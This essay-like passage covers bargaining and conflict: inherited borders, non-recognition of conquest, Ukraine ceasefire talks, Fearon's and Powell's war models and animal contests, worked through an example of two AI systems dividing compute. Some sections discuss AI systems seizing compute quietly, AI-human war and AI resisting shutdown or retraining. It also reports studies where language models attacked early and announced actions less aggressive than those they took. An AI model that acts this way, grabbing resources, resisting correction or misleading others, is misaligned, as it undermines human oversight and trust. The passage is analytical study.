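The Badinter Commission applied the rule to the war in Yugoslavia. The European Community set up this panel of five constitutional-court presidents in August 1991, as the country was breaking up. Serbia asked whether the internal boundaries separating it from Croatia and Bosnia were now international frontiers. In January 1992 the commission answered that they became frontiers at independence, that only a free agreement could move them, and that a change by force had no legal effect. It also found that Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia had minority rights but no right to new borders. In *The Opinions of the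 Badinter Arbitration Committee*, Pellet (1992) defended the answer and added that neither side may demand a border change as a condition of peace.

The commission relied on the 1986 judgment and quoted its sentence about the need to spare new states "fratricidal struggles", but left off the end, where the judges tied those struggles to the withdrawal of an administering power. Yugoslavia was a federation breaking up from within, and Serbia was largely disputing whether the rule covered such a case. Applying the rule also required choosing which boundaries to inherit. The republics' borders qualified, but Kosovo was a province inside Serbia, and governments still disagree about its status.

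War broke out in Bosnia three months after the opinion and killed about 100,000 people. Pellet had warned that lawyers could not restore peace with words alone. But the boundaries survived and are now the international borders of Croatia and Bosnia.

States seem to settle on old administrative lines as borders even when no court is involved. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders of the twentieth century, whether they came from secession, partition or force. Most followed earlier administrative lines rather than the edges of national groups or terrain that was easy to defend. The borders that followed administrative lines also led to fewer territorial disputes later, and those disputes were much less likely to turn into military confrontations.

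Carter and Goemans argue that an old line gives negotiators somewhere to stop when they have to settle quickly, and gives everybody the same expectation about where the border will be in future. The second point is the logic of a possession convention applied to provinces. The finding is a correlation, though. States that part on good terms may be more likely to keep the old line and also less likely to fight afterwards, whichever line they choose.

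### Refusing to recognise conquest

Outsiders can also try to make conquest less valuable. In January 1932 the United States announced that it would not recognise the results of Japan's seizure of Manchuria. For half a century from 1940, it also refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. A 1970 United Nations declaration made it a general rule that states should not recognise the acquisition of land by force. The conqueror still has the land but lacks a title that others accept, which makes it harder to attract trade and investment there.

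The compute example suggests that non-recognition can remove only part of the reward. If other parties refuse to deal with A over the 10 units it seized, the units are useless to A until there is an agreement. A then gets 75 from the deal instead of 80, the same as if it had only locked B out of the units. Even perfect non-recognition therefore removes only half of A's gain from the seizure, because B's position is still weaker. To remove the other half, someone has to return the units or make A bargain as if they were still B's. Non-recognition also makes recognition valuable in itself, which gives A a reason to keep the units in the hope of bargaining for recognition later.

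Fazal (2022) notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, and that such disappearances have since become rare. In 2001 the political scientist Mark Zacher published a count of territorial wars since 1648. About four in five of those before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with only 12 of the 40 between 1946 and 2000. Zacher attributed the decline to a "territorial integrity norm" that, in his account, emerged after 1919, became generally accepted between 1945 and 1975, and was strongest from 1976.

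Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used a fuller list of conquest attempts over the same period and found that attempts to conquer whole states had indeed become rare, but attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, preferring places with few people and no garrison.

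Political scientists call this a fait accompli. The victim has to choose between accepting a small loss and starting a war over it, and often accepts the loss. In earlier work covering the years since 1918, Altman counted 112 land grabs of this kind and only 13 cases in which a state gained land by openly threatening first. A threat gives the other side time to prepare and a chance to refuse. After a quick seizure, the victim has to escalate to get the land back.

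Non-recognition has a mixed record. It may have helped make large conquests unattractive, but nuclear weapons, alliances and growing trade arrived in the same decades, and Zacher's count cannot separate its effect from theirs. The norm may also be older than he thought. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) describes practices of non-conquest among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century, which scholars usually treat as a period of unrestrained conquest.

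Nonrecognition seems to do much less against small seizures. Other governments are unlikely to give up much trade over an uninhabited strip of land, so the penalty is small. Nonrecognition may also fail to remove the reward that motivates the seizure. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the economic or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states seize it. They argue that people often take territory to be seen taking it, and trace many of these attempts to the career incentives of military officers. An officer could earn a promotion this way even if foreign governments never accepted the new border.

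### The line of contact in Ukraine

The negotiations over Ukraine involve all three rules. Ukraine's internationally recognised border is an inherited administrative line, the one it had as a Soviet republic. The pre-war line could be the one before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 or before its annexation of Crimea in 2014. The line of contact is where the armies now stand.

President Volodymyr Zelensky has offered to stop fighting at the line of contact without recognizing Russia's annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (30 November 2026). He called such a ceasefire "a very big compromise" in an Al Jazeera interview covered in Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine Ready for Ceasefire on Front Line*. Under this offer, Russia would keep control of the land for now, and Ukraine would keep its legal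 claim to it.

Russia has not accepted. On 16 November 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, ruled out any ceasefire, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin rejects potential ceasefires with Ukraine* (2026), which cited the Russian state agency TASS. Moscow wants Ukraine to hand over the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that the Russian army has failed to capture, which Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc* puts at about 5,180 square kilometres. On 3 December the Kremlin was still complaining that "three points" were missing from the peace proposals, according to Kostenko's *Кремлю не вистачає "три пункти" у пропозиціях щодо припинення війни* (2026).

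So Russia is asking for more than the "keep what you hold" rule would give it. Its demand does follow old administrative lines, since it claims the two regions up to their boundaries. Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reported on 11 November that American negotiators had proposed redrawing those boundaries so that Russia could claim to have captured both regions in full. Ukraine would have kept the cities it still held there. Kyiv rejected the proposal, and a Ukrainian source said it would never recognise the occupation, "neither de facto nor de jure".

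Washington has tried other ways to resolve the dispute over the line. An October plan would have made Donbas, which the two regions make up, a demilitarised zone, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), which relied on a report in The Economist. During talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas in return for NATO membership. The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026) reported that Zelensky said nobody had raised this before. Outlook India's *The Price Of Ukraine’s NATO Ambition* reported that he would not give up territory voluntarily but could put a full settlement with security guarantees to a referendum.

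The NATO question is about what would protect the line of contact after the fighting stopped. Ukraine wants credible guarantees against another invasion. *Kremlin says Europe hindering Ukraine peace prospects* (2026) reported that Peskov objected on 29 November to any European contingent in Ukraine. Without some such protection, the line would be a poor predictor of what territory Ukraine could keep.

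The order in which each side wants a ceasefire and a settlement also recalls Korea. A ceasefire before the terms are settled would stop the loss of life and land, but it would also remove whatever pressure Russia thinks its army is exerting. Admiral Joy disliked the 30-day line for the same reason. A government that demands land it has not captured presumably expects to take it by fighting on, or wants its opponent to believe so. If Russia expects that, its real fallback is the war's likely outcome, and the present front matters only as a starting position.

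RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argues that other powers may be more tempted to try conquest if Moscow keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if the transfer wins international recognition. Altman's findings suggest that recognition matters most for conquests on this scale and least for the small grabs that have been more common since 1945.

### Parties that are not states

The scramble for ground before a settlement depends only on incentives, so AI systems should be prone to it too. Agreeing early on a date for counting holdings would reduce the scramble, but it would also remove a source of pressure to finish the talks.

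Two parties can inherit a dividing line only if an earlier authority governed both. Two systems once run by the same company would meet that condition, and the company's allocation logs ought to be far better evidence of the old line than the maps of French West Africa, provided that neither system could edit them. Systems built by rival companies have no such shared authority. They might still converge on some older division that both can see, but Carter and Goemans studied borders between states, so their work doesn't show how likely that is.

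Non-recognition depends on third parties that the seizer wants to deal with. A state has nearly two hundred other states to deal with. Two AI systems might have cloud providers, banks and courts, some of which could do more than a foreign ministry can. For example, a provider that controls access to the machines could lock A out of the 10 seized units and return them to B. That would remove the half of the reward that non-recognition leaves in place. If the two systems controlled their own hardware and needed nobody else, withholding recognition would have no effect.

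Land is also an unusual thing to fight over because it can't be copied or hidden, and an occupying army is hard to miss. An AI system could take computing power quickly and in small amounts, perhaps without the other side noticing for some time. That makes Altman's pattern of small seizures a reasonable warning, although officers' careers explain part of that pattern and have no obvious counterpart in software. States also usually survive a lost war and go on dealing with their neighbours for generations, whereas an AI system that loses may be shut down and have no later chance to reopen the question.

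## The expected outcome of open conflict

A party that expects to gain by fighting, as Russia may in Ukraine, compares every offer with the outcome it expects from war. That expected outcome is its fallback. In the compute example, the fallback is 24 units for A and 36 for B, which leads to a deal of 54 and 66. Political scientists have studied this fallback for decades, mostly to explain why wars happen.

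### War as a costly lottery

Much of that work builds on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so whatever settlement it ends in, both sides would have been better off accepting it beforehand. Fearon wanted to know why leaders who understand this still fight.

In his model, two states, A and B, dispute something that can be divided, such as a stretch of territory. Let x be A's share, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, on the same scale as the territory. If both states are risk-neutral, their average payoffs from war are

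A: p − cA

B: 1 − p − cB

A prefers a settlement to war if A's share is more than p − cA, and B does if A's share is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any division between those two values to war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting is costly, however lopsided the odds are. A state that is 90% sure of winning can still gain by accepting a settlement near 0.9, because it avoids the costs of war. Risk aversion widens the range.

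Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each of them at least $31 is better for both than fighting.

In the compute example, A accepts anything above 24 units. B needs more than 36, so A can get at most 84. The range of deals both would accept is therefore 60 units wide. A fight would destroy 40 of those units, and the other 20 exist only if the systems cooperate. The Nash solution is the midpoint of the range, which gives A 54 units.

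B holds 30 units and expects 36 from a fight, so it has a good reason to demand more. If A handed over 7 units, A would have 63 and B 37, and both would be better off than if they fought, even without the 20 units that cooperation adds. A common explanation of war, that one side expects to gain by it, therefore explains why B would demand more but not why A would refuse.

### How the parties can still end up fighting

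Fearon found two convincing explanations for war between fully rational states. One is that each has private information about its strength or determination, and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is that the states cannot commit to keeping a deal.

Private information matters because the bargaining range depends on what the parties believe. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy them. The same can happen to A and B. Suppose a fight would destroy only 10 of their 100 units, so the winner gets 90. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and expects 72 units. B puts its own chance at 0.6 and expects 54. Their expectations add up to 126, more than the 100 units available, so there is no deal both prefer to fighting. They can't both be right, because a fight leaves only 90 units.

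Less overconfidence is needed to cause a fight when fighting destroys less. If 90 units would survive, the two systems have no deal once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 1.33. If only 60 units would survive, as in the original example, even two systems that were both certain of winning would each expect 60 units and could accept an even split.

Fully rational parties with the same information should not disagree about the odds of winning, a principle Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. Nationalist feeling can distort a leader's estimate, and analysts can reach different answers because war is complicated, but Fearon counts neither as a fully rational disagreement. Fully rational parties can therefore disagree only when one side has information the other lacks, such as the state of its weapons or its plan of attack. The two sides could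 share this information, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so each has reason to doubt the other even when the other is telling the truth.

*War Is in the Error Term* adds that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. The uncertainty that makes a war possible also makes its outbreak partly a matter of chance, so it is hard to explain why a particular war occurred.

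A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose A and B will share 120 units a year for ten years, and whoever wins a fight now gets 60 units a year from then on. B expects 36 units a year from fighting now, or 360 over the decade. But from next year, A will be strong enough to beat B for certain while destroying only 10 units. The fallback would then be (90, 0), and the Nash deal would give A 105 units and B 15.

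Even if A gave B the whole supply this year, B would end up with 120 units plus nine years at 15, or 255 in total, so B attacks now. Both do worse than under an even split, which would give each of them 600 units over the decade, while A expects only 240 from the war. A would willingly promise an even split, but B could not hold A to that promise after the balance changes. Fearon therefore attributes preventive war to the inability to commit, not to the growth of a rival's power in itself.

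Fearon was less persuaded by a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but one side can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere, or the two sides can draw lots. He mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts among families by lottery.

If A and B had to award all 120 units to one of them, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as a fight. A would then average 48 units and B 72, twice what each expects from fighting. But if B lost the lottery, it would have nothing and could still expect 36 units from a fight, so it would have a reason to fight anyway. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem.

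### When holdings and strength diverge

Political scientists long argued over whether war is less likely when two states are equally strong, because neither can be confident of winning, or when one is far stronger, because the weaker state should give way. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) presents a model in which neither answer is right in general.

In Powell's model, two sides take turns proposing a division, and either can stop bargaining and try to impose a settlement by force. They agree on who would probably win, but each has private information about how much it would lose by fighting. Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it would do better by force than by bargaining with force ruled out. Because both sides lose something by fighting, at most one can be dissatisfied. The other side in effect makes the dissatisfied side a single offer, which the dissatisfied side either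 accepts or answers with force.

The satisfied side then has to decide how much risk of a fight to accept. Suppose again that a fight would destroy 10 units and that B would win with probability 0.6. B expects 54 units from fighting, more than the 40 it gets in the deal based on current holdings, so B is dissatisfied. Suppose also that B might lose another 6 units to repairs after a fight, and only B knows whether it would. A can offer 54, which B is sure to accept, and keep 66. Or A can offer 48. If B would need the repairs, it accepts and A keeps 72. If not, B fights and A gets only 36 on average. The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks the probability that B would need repairs is above five-sixths. A rational A may therefore accept almost a one-in-six risk of a fight to keep 6 more units.

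Now suppose A holds 40 of the 100 units and B holds 60, in line with their chances of winning. The deal based on current holdings then gives A 50 and B 70, which is more than each expects from fighting. Neither side is dissatisfied, so A has no reason to make a risky offer. This illustrates Powell's main result, that the risk of war is lowest when the existing distribution of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power. If both sides are risk-neutral, the risk never falls as the gap between the two distributions widens, though it may stay at zero while the gap is small. Powell found a counterexample for risk-averse parties in sufficiently asymmetric situations.

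The model also applies to lawsuits. A defendant who has paid nothing holds everything in dispute, so a stronger case for the plaintiff widens the gap between possession and power. In the model, widening that gap never makes a trial less likely. The statistical studies of power and war that Powell reviewed contradicted one another.

Powell's result supports letting the deal between A and B follow their relative strength, because a rule that protects holdings out of line with strength gives one side a reason to fight. But Powell assumes that the parties agree on the odds of winning. If A and B disagree about those odds, they can't tell which distribution would match their relative strength.

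### Dividing the surplus by strength as well

In the Nash solution, strength affects the fallback, but the parties then split the surplus equally. Esteban and Sákovics (2008) argue in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* that this is inconsistent, because a side that would do better in a fight over everything should also do better in a dispute over the surplus.

In one example, two siblings are dividing ten euros. If they went to court, legal costs would take seven euros, the stronger sibling would get two and the weaker would get one. Each must therefore receive at least that much, so they divide three euros that way and argue about the remaining seven. A court fight over the seven would again be wasteful and would again favour the stronger sibling by two to one. They keep making partial settlements in this way until the stronger sibling has 6.67 euros and the weaker has 3.33.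 The Nash solution would give them 5.50 and 4.50.

The same procedure works for A and B if a fight always leaves half of what they are fighting over and A always wins with probability 0.4. They start with 120 units and settle 24 for A and 36 for B. That leaves 60 units, from which a fight would give them 12 and 18 on average. The next amounts are 6 and 9, and so on. A's total is

24 + 12 + 6 + … = 48

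and B's is 72. A gets 6 units less than in the Nash solution.

The gap between the two solutions grows as conflict becomes more destructive. If conflict left only 10 of 120 units, the fallback would be (4, 6) and the Nash deal would be 59 and 61. The procedure of Esteban and Sákovics would still give 48 and 72, because it uses the ratio of the conflict payoffs, not the difference between them. Under their procedure, a side's relative advantage in conflict therefore counts as much when fighting would destroy almost everything as when it would destroy little.

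That conclusion holds only if, after each partial settlement, the parties can fight over the remainder without reopening what they have settled. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes limit the fighting, for example by sparing civilian targets. But a system that loses a fight over the last 15 units could then fight over the 105 already settled. If both sides expect that, the partial settlements give them no security, and an equal division of the surplus seems a more natural prediction.

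### Conflict between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems with broadly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. He accepts that both sides would normally gain from a settlement, but thinks the known obstacles to one would be unusually severe.

Humans and AI systems would struggle to agree on each side's odds of winning. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a probability of winning a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and the systems' plans may be hard to infer from their internal workings. Goldstein recognises that these problems might leave both sides equally uncertain, in which case they could still agree. But humans and AI systems may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may be certain that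 humans would win. Bluffing would work better than usual because neither side could easily rule out a surprising claim.

Their relative power might also change quickly. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and systems that help build their successors could speed this up. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. Sudden jumps, like the one that led B to attack in the ten-year example, are more dangerous.

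Some concessions would shift power. A system will be stronger in the next dispute if people allow it to improve itself, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. Compromise is hard to find because even a small concession changes the terms of the next bargain. In the compute example, a deal that gives A more compute may also improve A's odds in a later fight, since compute is a source of strength.

Goldstein also worries about how far a war would escalate. Human armies have often limited wars by stopping at a coastline or sparing cities, because both sides recognised the same limits. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, and so may be unable to offer matching restraint. If so, the partial settlements of Esteban and Sákovics would be especially fragile.

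Some of these arguments apply better than others to a dispute between two AI systems. Systems built in similar ways might weigh evidence alike and work at similar speeds, so they could find it easier to agree on the odds. They would still have no record of earlier wars to learn from, and either could suddenly become stronger.

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes the present legal situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means trying to disable the other side first. AI systems are property, so a company whose system pursues the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The system therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it.

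A treaty wouldn't solve this, because a side that had been destroyed could not enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make many small trades that courts can enforce, such as exchanging computing power for medical research. The value of future trade would give both sides a reason not to fight. They argue that a right not to be switched off, on its own, would do less to prevent conflict, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as the systems became more capable, and because it would create nothing new for the two sides to share.

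Even a successful settlement may leave the weaker side badly off. Fearon showed that a deal better than war exists, but if war would be a disaster for one side, almost any deal is better for that side. Suppose A can win for certain while destroying only 10 units. Every deal then gives B between 0 and 30 units, and the Nash solution gives it 15. If A could win without destroying anything and produce all 120 units alone, B would get nothing. Goldstein leaves such extreme differences out of his analysis, comparing them to people stepping on anthills.

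Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value even if AI systems become better at every task. The systems' time may be so valuable that they would rather pay people to do the less valuable work. That is a good reason to expect some trade, but the trade might not pay people enough to live on. Esteban and Sákovics follow Thomas Hobbes in treating agreements as a product of the parties' might. They don't claim that their agreements are fair, and would apply moral judgement to the conditions from which the bargaining starts.

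### Language models in crisis games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 simulated conflict games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round, two copies of a model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each player from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but the players usually weren't told this limit.

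| Version (80 games each) | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who could exchange public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first round. Sonnet never attacked in the first two versions, while 96.3% of GPT-5's games across all four versions ended in war. In games of known length, many of the models reasoned backwards from the last round, when restraint no longer had any benefit, and concluded that they should attack earlier. Messages reduced the number of wars even though promises were not binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance.

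These results are more relevant to commitment than to bargaining. Each player has an incentive to attack a peaceful opponent and cannot offer that opponent a larger share instead. The game has no equivalent of B's solution in the compute example, which is to ask A for 7 units.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, they announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

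Announcements were often misleading when the stakes rose. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions at middle levels and 60% at high levels were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent that judged Claude's later threats by its earlier honesty would have underestimated them. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It won 75% of those games and lost all the games without one.

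Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. Another possible reason is that every game produced a winner by design, so a losing model may have seen little benefit in conceding part of what was at stake.

The scoring matters even more in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which models compete one against one with limited information. The models accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. A win gave the winner 3 points, and peace gave each player 1. Assuming that losers score nothing and draws are rare, a model should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one third. The two players' chances add to 1, so at least one of them is above that level. If they agree on the odds and care only about their average score, they should never make peace.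 Fearon's result doesn't apply because the players' combined score is 3 points if they fight and only 2 if they make peace.

These three games suggest that some models attack early when they can't make binding agreements, and that their announcements are poor evidence of what they will do. But none of the games lets models divide a resource with war as the fallback. In a direct test, models could propose any division of the resource, and fighting would destroy part of it.

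### Estimating the odds, and paying to improve them

To compute this fallback, a system needs to know who would win and how much would survive. Write W for the units that survive a fight and p for A's chance of winning. If both sides accept the same estimates, A's share in the Nash solution is

60 + (p − 0.5) × W

An error of 0.1 in the estimate of A's chance of winning shifts the deal by 6 units if 60 units would survive a fight and by 9 if 90 would, so the odds matter less as conflict becomes more destructive.

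It is hard to verify who would win a conflict. A system can count another's chips, but an unknown flaw in its own defences may decide the fight, and a secret weapon may lose its value once the other side hears of it. Fighting would show who is stronger, but it would cause the losses the parties want to avoid. They might reveal some of their strength through tests or limited contests, but this would help only if neither could fake the result.

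Whether the fallback invites extortion depends on whether the threat of war is genuine. B holds 30 units and expects 36 from a fight, so it would have a reason to attack even if it could not influence A's offer. Its demand for more is therefore not extortion in the sense used here. But suppose A holds 60 and B holds 40. Both would now lose by fighting. If they still treat conflict as the fallback, B gets 66 units instead of the 50 it would get if they started from current holdings, a gain of 16 from the prospect of a war that neither side has a reason to start. A side could gain still more by planning the fight to damage the other instead of to win.

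The fallback also rewards spending on weapons. In the original example, A gains 6 units by raising its chance of winning by 0.1. B has the same incentive, so both can waste resources on arms, just as they can on raids before a count of holdings. Under the solution of Esteban and Sákovics, the same improvement gains A 12 units, which doubles the incentive to arm.

If A and B agree on the odds, this fallback never produces a deal that is worse for either side than fighting, whereas a deal based on current holdings can. If they disagree, they may fight even when many deals would be acceptable to both. Suppose that 60 units would survive a fight and each system thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning. Each expects 36 units from fighting, so both would be better off with an even split. But if each calculates the Nash deal from its own estimate, each demands 66 units, for a total of 132, which is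 more than there is to divide. In DiGiovanni's model, they would then carry out their no-deal policies and fight.

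## Measuring strength without fighting

If A and B each think they have a 0.6 chance of winning, together they will demand more compute than there is. If they could learn the true odds with few resources, they could calculate the conflict fallback and divide the 120 units without a fight. Since the 1970s, biologists have studied how animals deal with a similar problem when two of them want the same mate or territory.

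### Roaring contests

In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker argued that natural selection should favour animals that assess a rival before fighting it. If an animal can tell that it would probably lose, it does better to leave before it gets hurt. Biologists call the ability to win a fight "resource-holding potential".

Clutton-Brock and Albon (1979) studied how stags on the Scottish island of Rum assess each other's strength without fighting in *The Roaring of Red Deer and the Evolution of Honest Advertisement*. The stags compete for groups of females every autumn. Clutton-Brock (1982) points out in *The functions of antlers* that fights between males of the larger deer species are not rare and that injuries are common.

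Clutton-Brock described the fieldwork to Sridhar. The researchers watched the deer for four breeding seasons, from 1974 to 1977, in an area of about 12 square kilometres, where they could recognise 60 or 70 females and about as many males. They noted how often stags roared and how encounters ended, and played recorded roars to stags through loudspeakers. They concluded that stags judge each other's fighting ability by their roaring when neither is obviously bigger.

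A weak stag can't simply roar like a strong one, because roaring and fighting both depend on the condition of his muscles. Stags roar several times a minute, day and night, during a season in which they do not feed, and their roars become quieter and less frequent as they tire. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, distinguish signals that an animal cannot fake, called indices, from signals that an animal could fake, but only by losing more than it gained. Roaring is an index under Clutton-Brock's explanation. Assessing a rival also takes effort, because a challenger has to roar hard himself to make the rival show what he can do.

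### The sequential assessment game

In 1983 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled a contest between two animals as a way of collecting information. At the start, neither animal knows which of them is stronger. Each bout of display or wrestling gives both a reading of the difference in their strength, with some random error. Each animal averages its readings so far and retreats once the average falls below a giving-up level. That level starts very low, because one bad reading is weak evidence, and rises as readings accumulate.

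The random errors partly cancel out, so the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of bouts. Suppose the typical error in one reading is 1, and an animal trusts the result only when the difference is at least twice the error in its average. If the true difference is 1, that takes 4 bouts. If it is 0.25, it takes 64. The model therefore predicts short contests between unequal animals and long ones between equals. It also predicts that animals start with displays that take little effort or risk, and move on to more tiring or dangerous behaviour, which gives more accurate information, only if the displays don't settle which animal is stronger.

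Two evenly matched AI systems might settle a dispute more easily than two evenly matched stags. The stags need to find out which of them is stronger because only one can keep the females. A and B can divide compute, and if neither can tell who is stronger, an even split is probably close to the right answer, unless a tiny advantage would decide the whole conflict.

### What the loser knows

Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood explain in Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* that short contests between unequal animals do not prove that animals compare themselves with their rivals, although biologists thought so for years. An animal could instead fight until it reaches its own limit, without learning anything about its opponent. Phil Taylor and Elwood simulated a population that followed this rule, called self-assessment, and found the same pattern. When two animals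 differ greatly in size, the loser is usually very small and soon gives up, whereas the loser of a closer match tends to be bigger and lasts longer.

Taylor and Elwood recommended looking at the winner's size and the loser's size separately. Under a third rule, cumulative assessment, an animal quits when the damage it has suffered reaches a limit. This complicates the test because bigger opponents do more damage, so the fight ends sooner even if the loser never compares itself with the winner. Researchers can distinguish this rule from mutual assessment by studying contests between evenly matched pairs.

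| Rule | Effect of a bigger loser | Effect of a bigger winner | Effect of size in evenly matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Longer contest | None, or longer | Bigger pairs last longer |
| Cumulative assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest | Bigger pairs last longer |
| Mutual assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest | None |

Many animals know less about their rivals than they appear to. Males of one orb-weaving spider stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs side by side, as if to compare them, but the winner's size has no effect on how long the contest lasts. Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined many such studies and found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment.

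In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) expected animals with dangerous weapons to be the ones that compare their strength with an opponent's (mutual assessment), since they have most to lose from a hopeless fight. Instead, across 22 species that fight with weapons, the average pattern fitted self-assessment, in which an animal decides when to retreat without gauging its opponent. Of 14 species with less dangerous contests, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither. The researchers suggest that where losers rarely get another chance to breed, an animal gains so little by retreating that it fights however strong its opponent is. Males of some fig wasps, for example, fight to the death inside the fruit.

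Animals do not always fit neatly into one category. *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* (Briffa and Elwood, 2009) warns that the tests can still mislead, and *Further mismeasures of animal contests* (2019) argues that one animal may use different rules at different times. Mangrove killifish, for example, seem to compare sizes during displays but learn nothing more about each other once they start fighting. This may explain why the *Chapter 11 Summary* on an Oxford University Press textbook's companion site states that most species do at least some mutual assessment at first.

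Few researchers have run the newer tests on mammals. The playback experiments on Rum are some evidence that stags listen to their rivals, because the roars came from a loudspeaker and the stags had no rival to look at. But a stag might answer a roar without using it to decide when to leave.

The difference between the rules matters a great deal for bargainers because self-assessment doesn't let the two sides find out which is stronger without a contest. The stronger animal still tends to win, but only after the loser has endured as much as it was willing to.

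### Champions and courts

People have sometimes sent a few fighters to settle a dispute for everyone else. According to Herodotus, Sparta and Argos agreed in the sixth century BC that 300 men from each side would fight for the plain of Thyrea while both armies went home. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The two Argives ran home to announce their victory. The Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead, and Sparta claimed that he had won because the Argives had left. The armies came back and fought a full battle, with heavy losses on both sides.

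English judges had more success with fights over land.

*Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes how, from the Norman Conquest until 1179, English courts usually decided who owned disputed land by combat when the evidence was poor. The claimant and the current holder each hired a champion, and the champions fought with short clubs and shields. A champion lost if he died or cried "craven". If both were still standing when the stars came out, the holder kept the land. The historian M. J. Russell found only one death in a land case.

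Good champions were expensive. In the thirteenth century, the Abbot of Glastonbury agreed to pay Henry of Fernberg £20 in instalments, while John of Smerill, a lesser champion, agreed to fight for £8, payable only if he won. Leeson models the trial as an auction in which both sides pay their bids, whoever wins, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on champions. If the land is worth 60 to one side and 40 to the other, they spend 14.4 and 9.6, and the side that values it more wins 60% of the time.

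In an ordinary auction, the side that values the land more would always win but would have to pay just over 40. Leeson counts battle's smaller total of 24 as an advantage, because whoever receives the money has a reason to stir up false claims. Battle gives the land to the side that values it less 40% of the time, which adds an average loss of 8 and brings its total cost to 32, compared with 40 for the auction. Getting the land to the right person mattered because it was hard to sell afterwards, as a seller often needed the consent of both his lord and his heirs.

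Leeson's view contradicts nearly all earlier writing on trial by battle. Montesquieu called the practice "monstrous", and the judge Richard Posner listed it among legal practices that nobody defends any more. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to mock modern trials, and Todd Zywicki agreed with him that the fights were pure waste. Leeson replies that trial by battle declined in land cases just as land became easier to sell, as his theory predicts. But in 1179 Henry II also began to let landholders choose a jury of knights instead, so a better way of establishing the facts may explain the decline equally well. Spending also depends on wealth, not only on how much someone values the land, although the courts seem to have barred battles between people of very different status.

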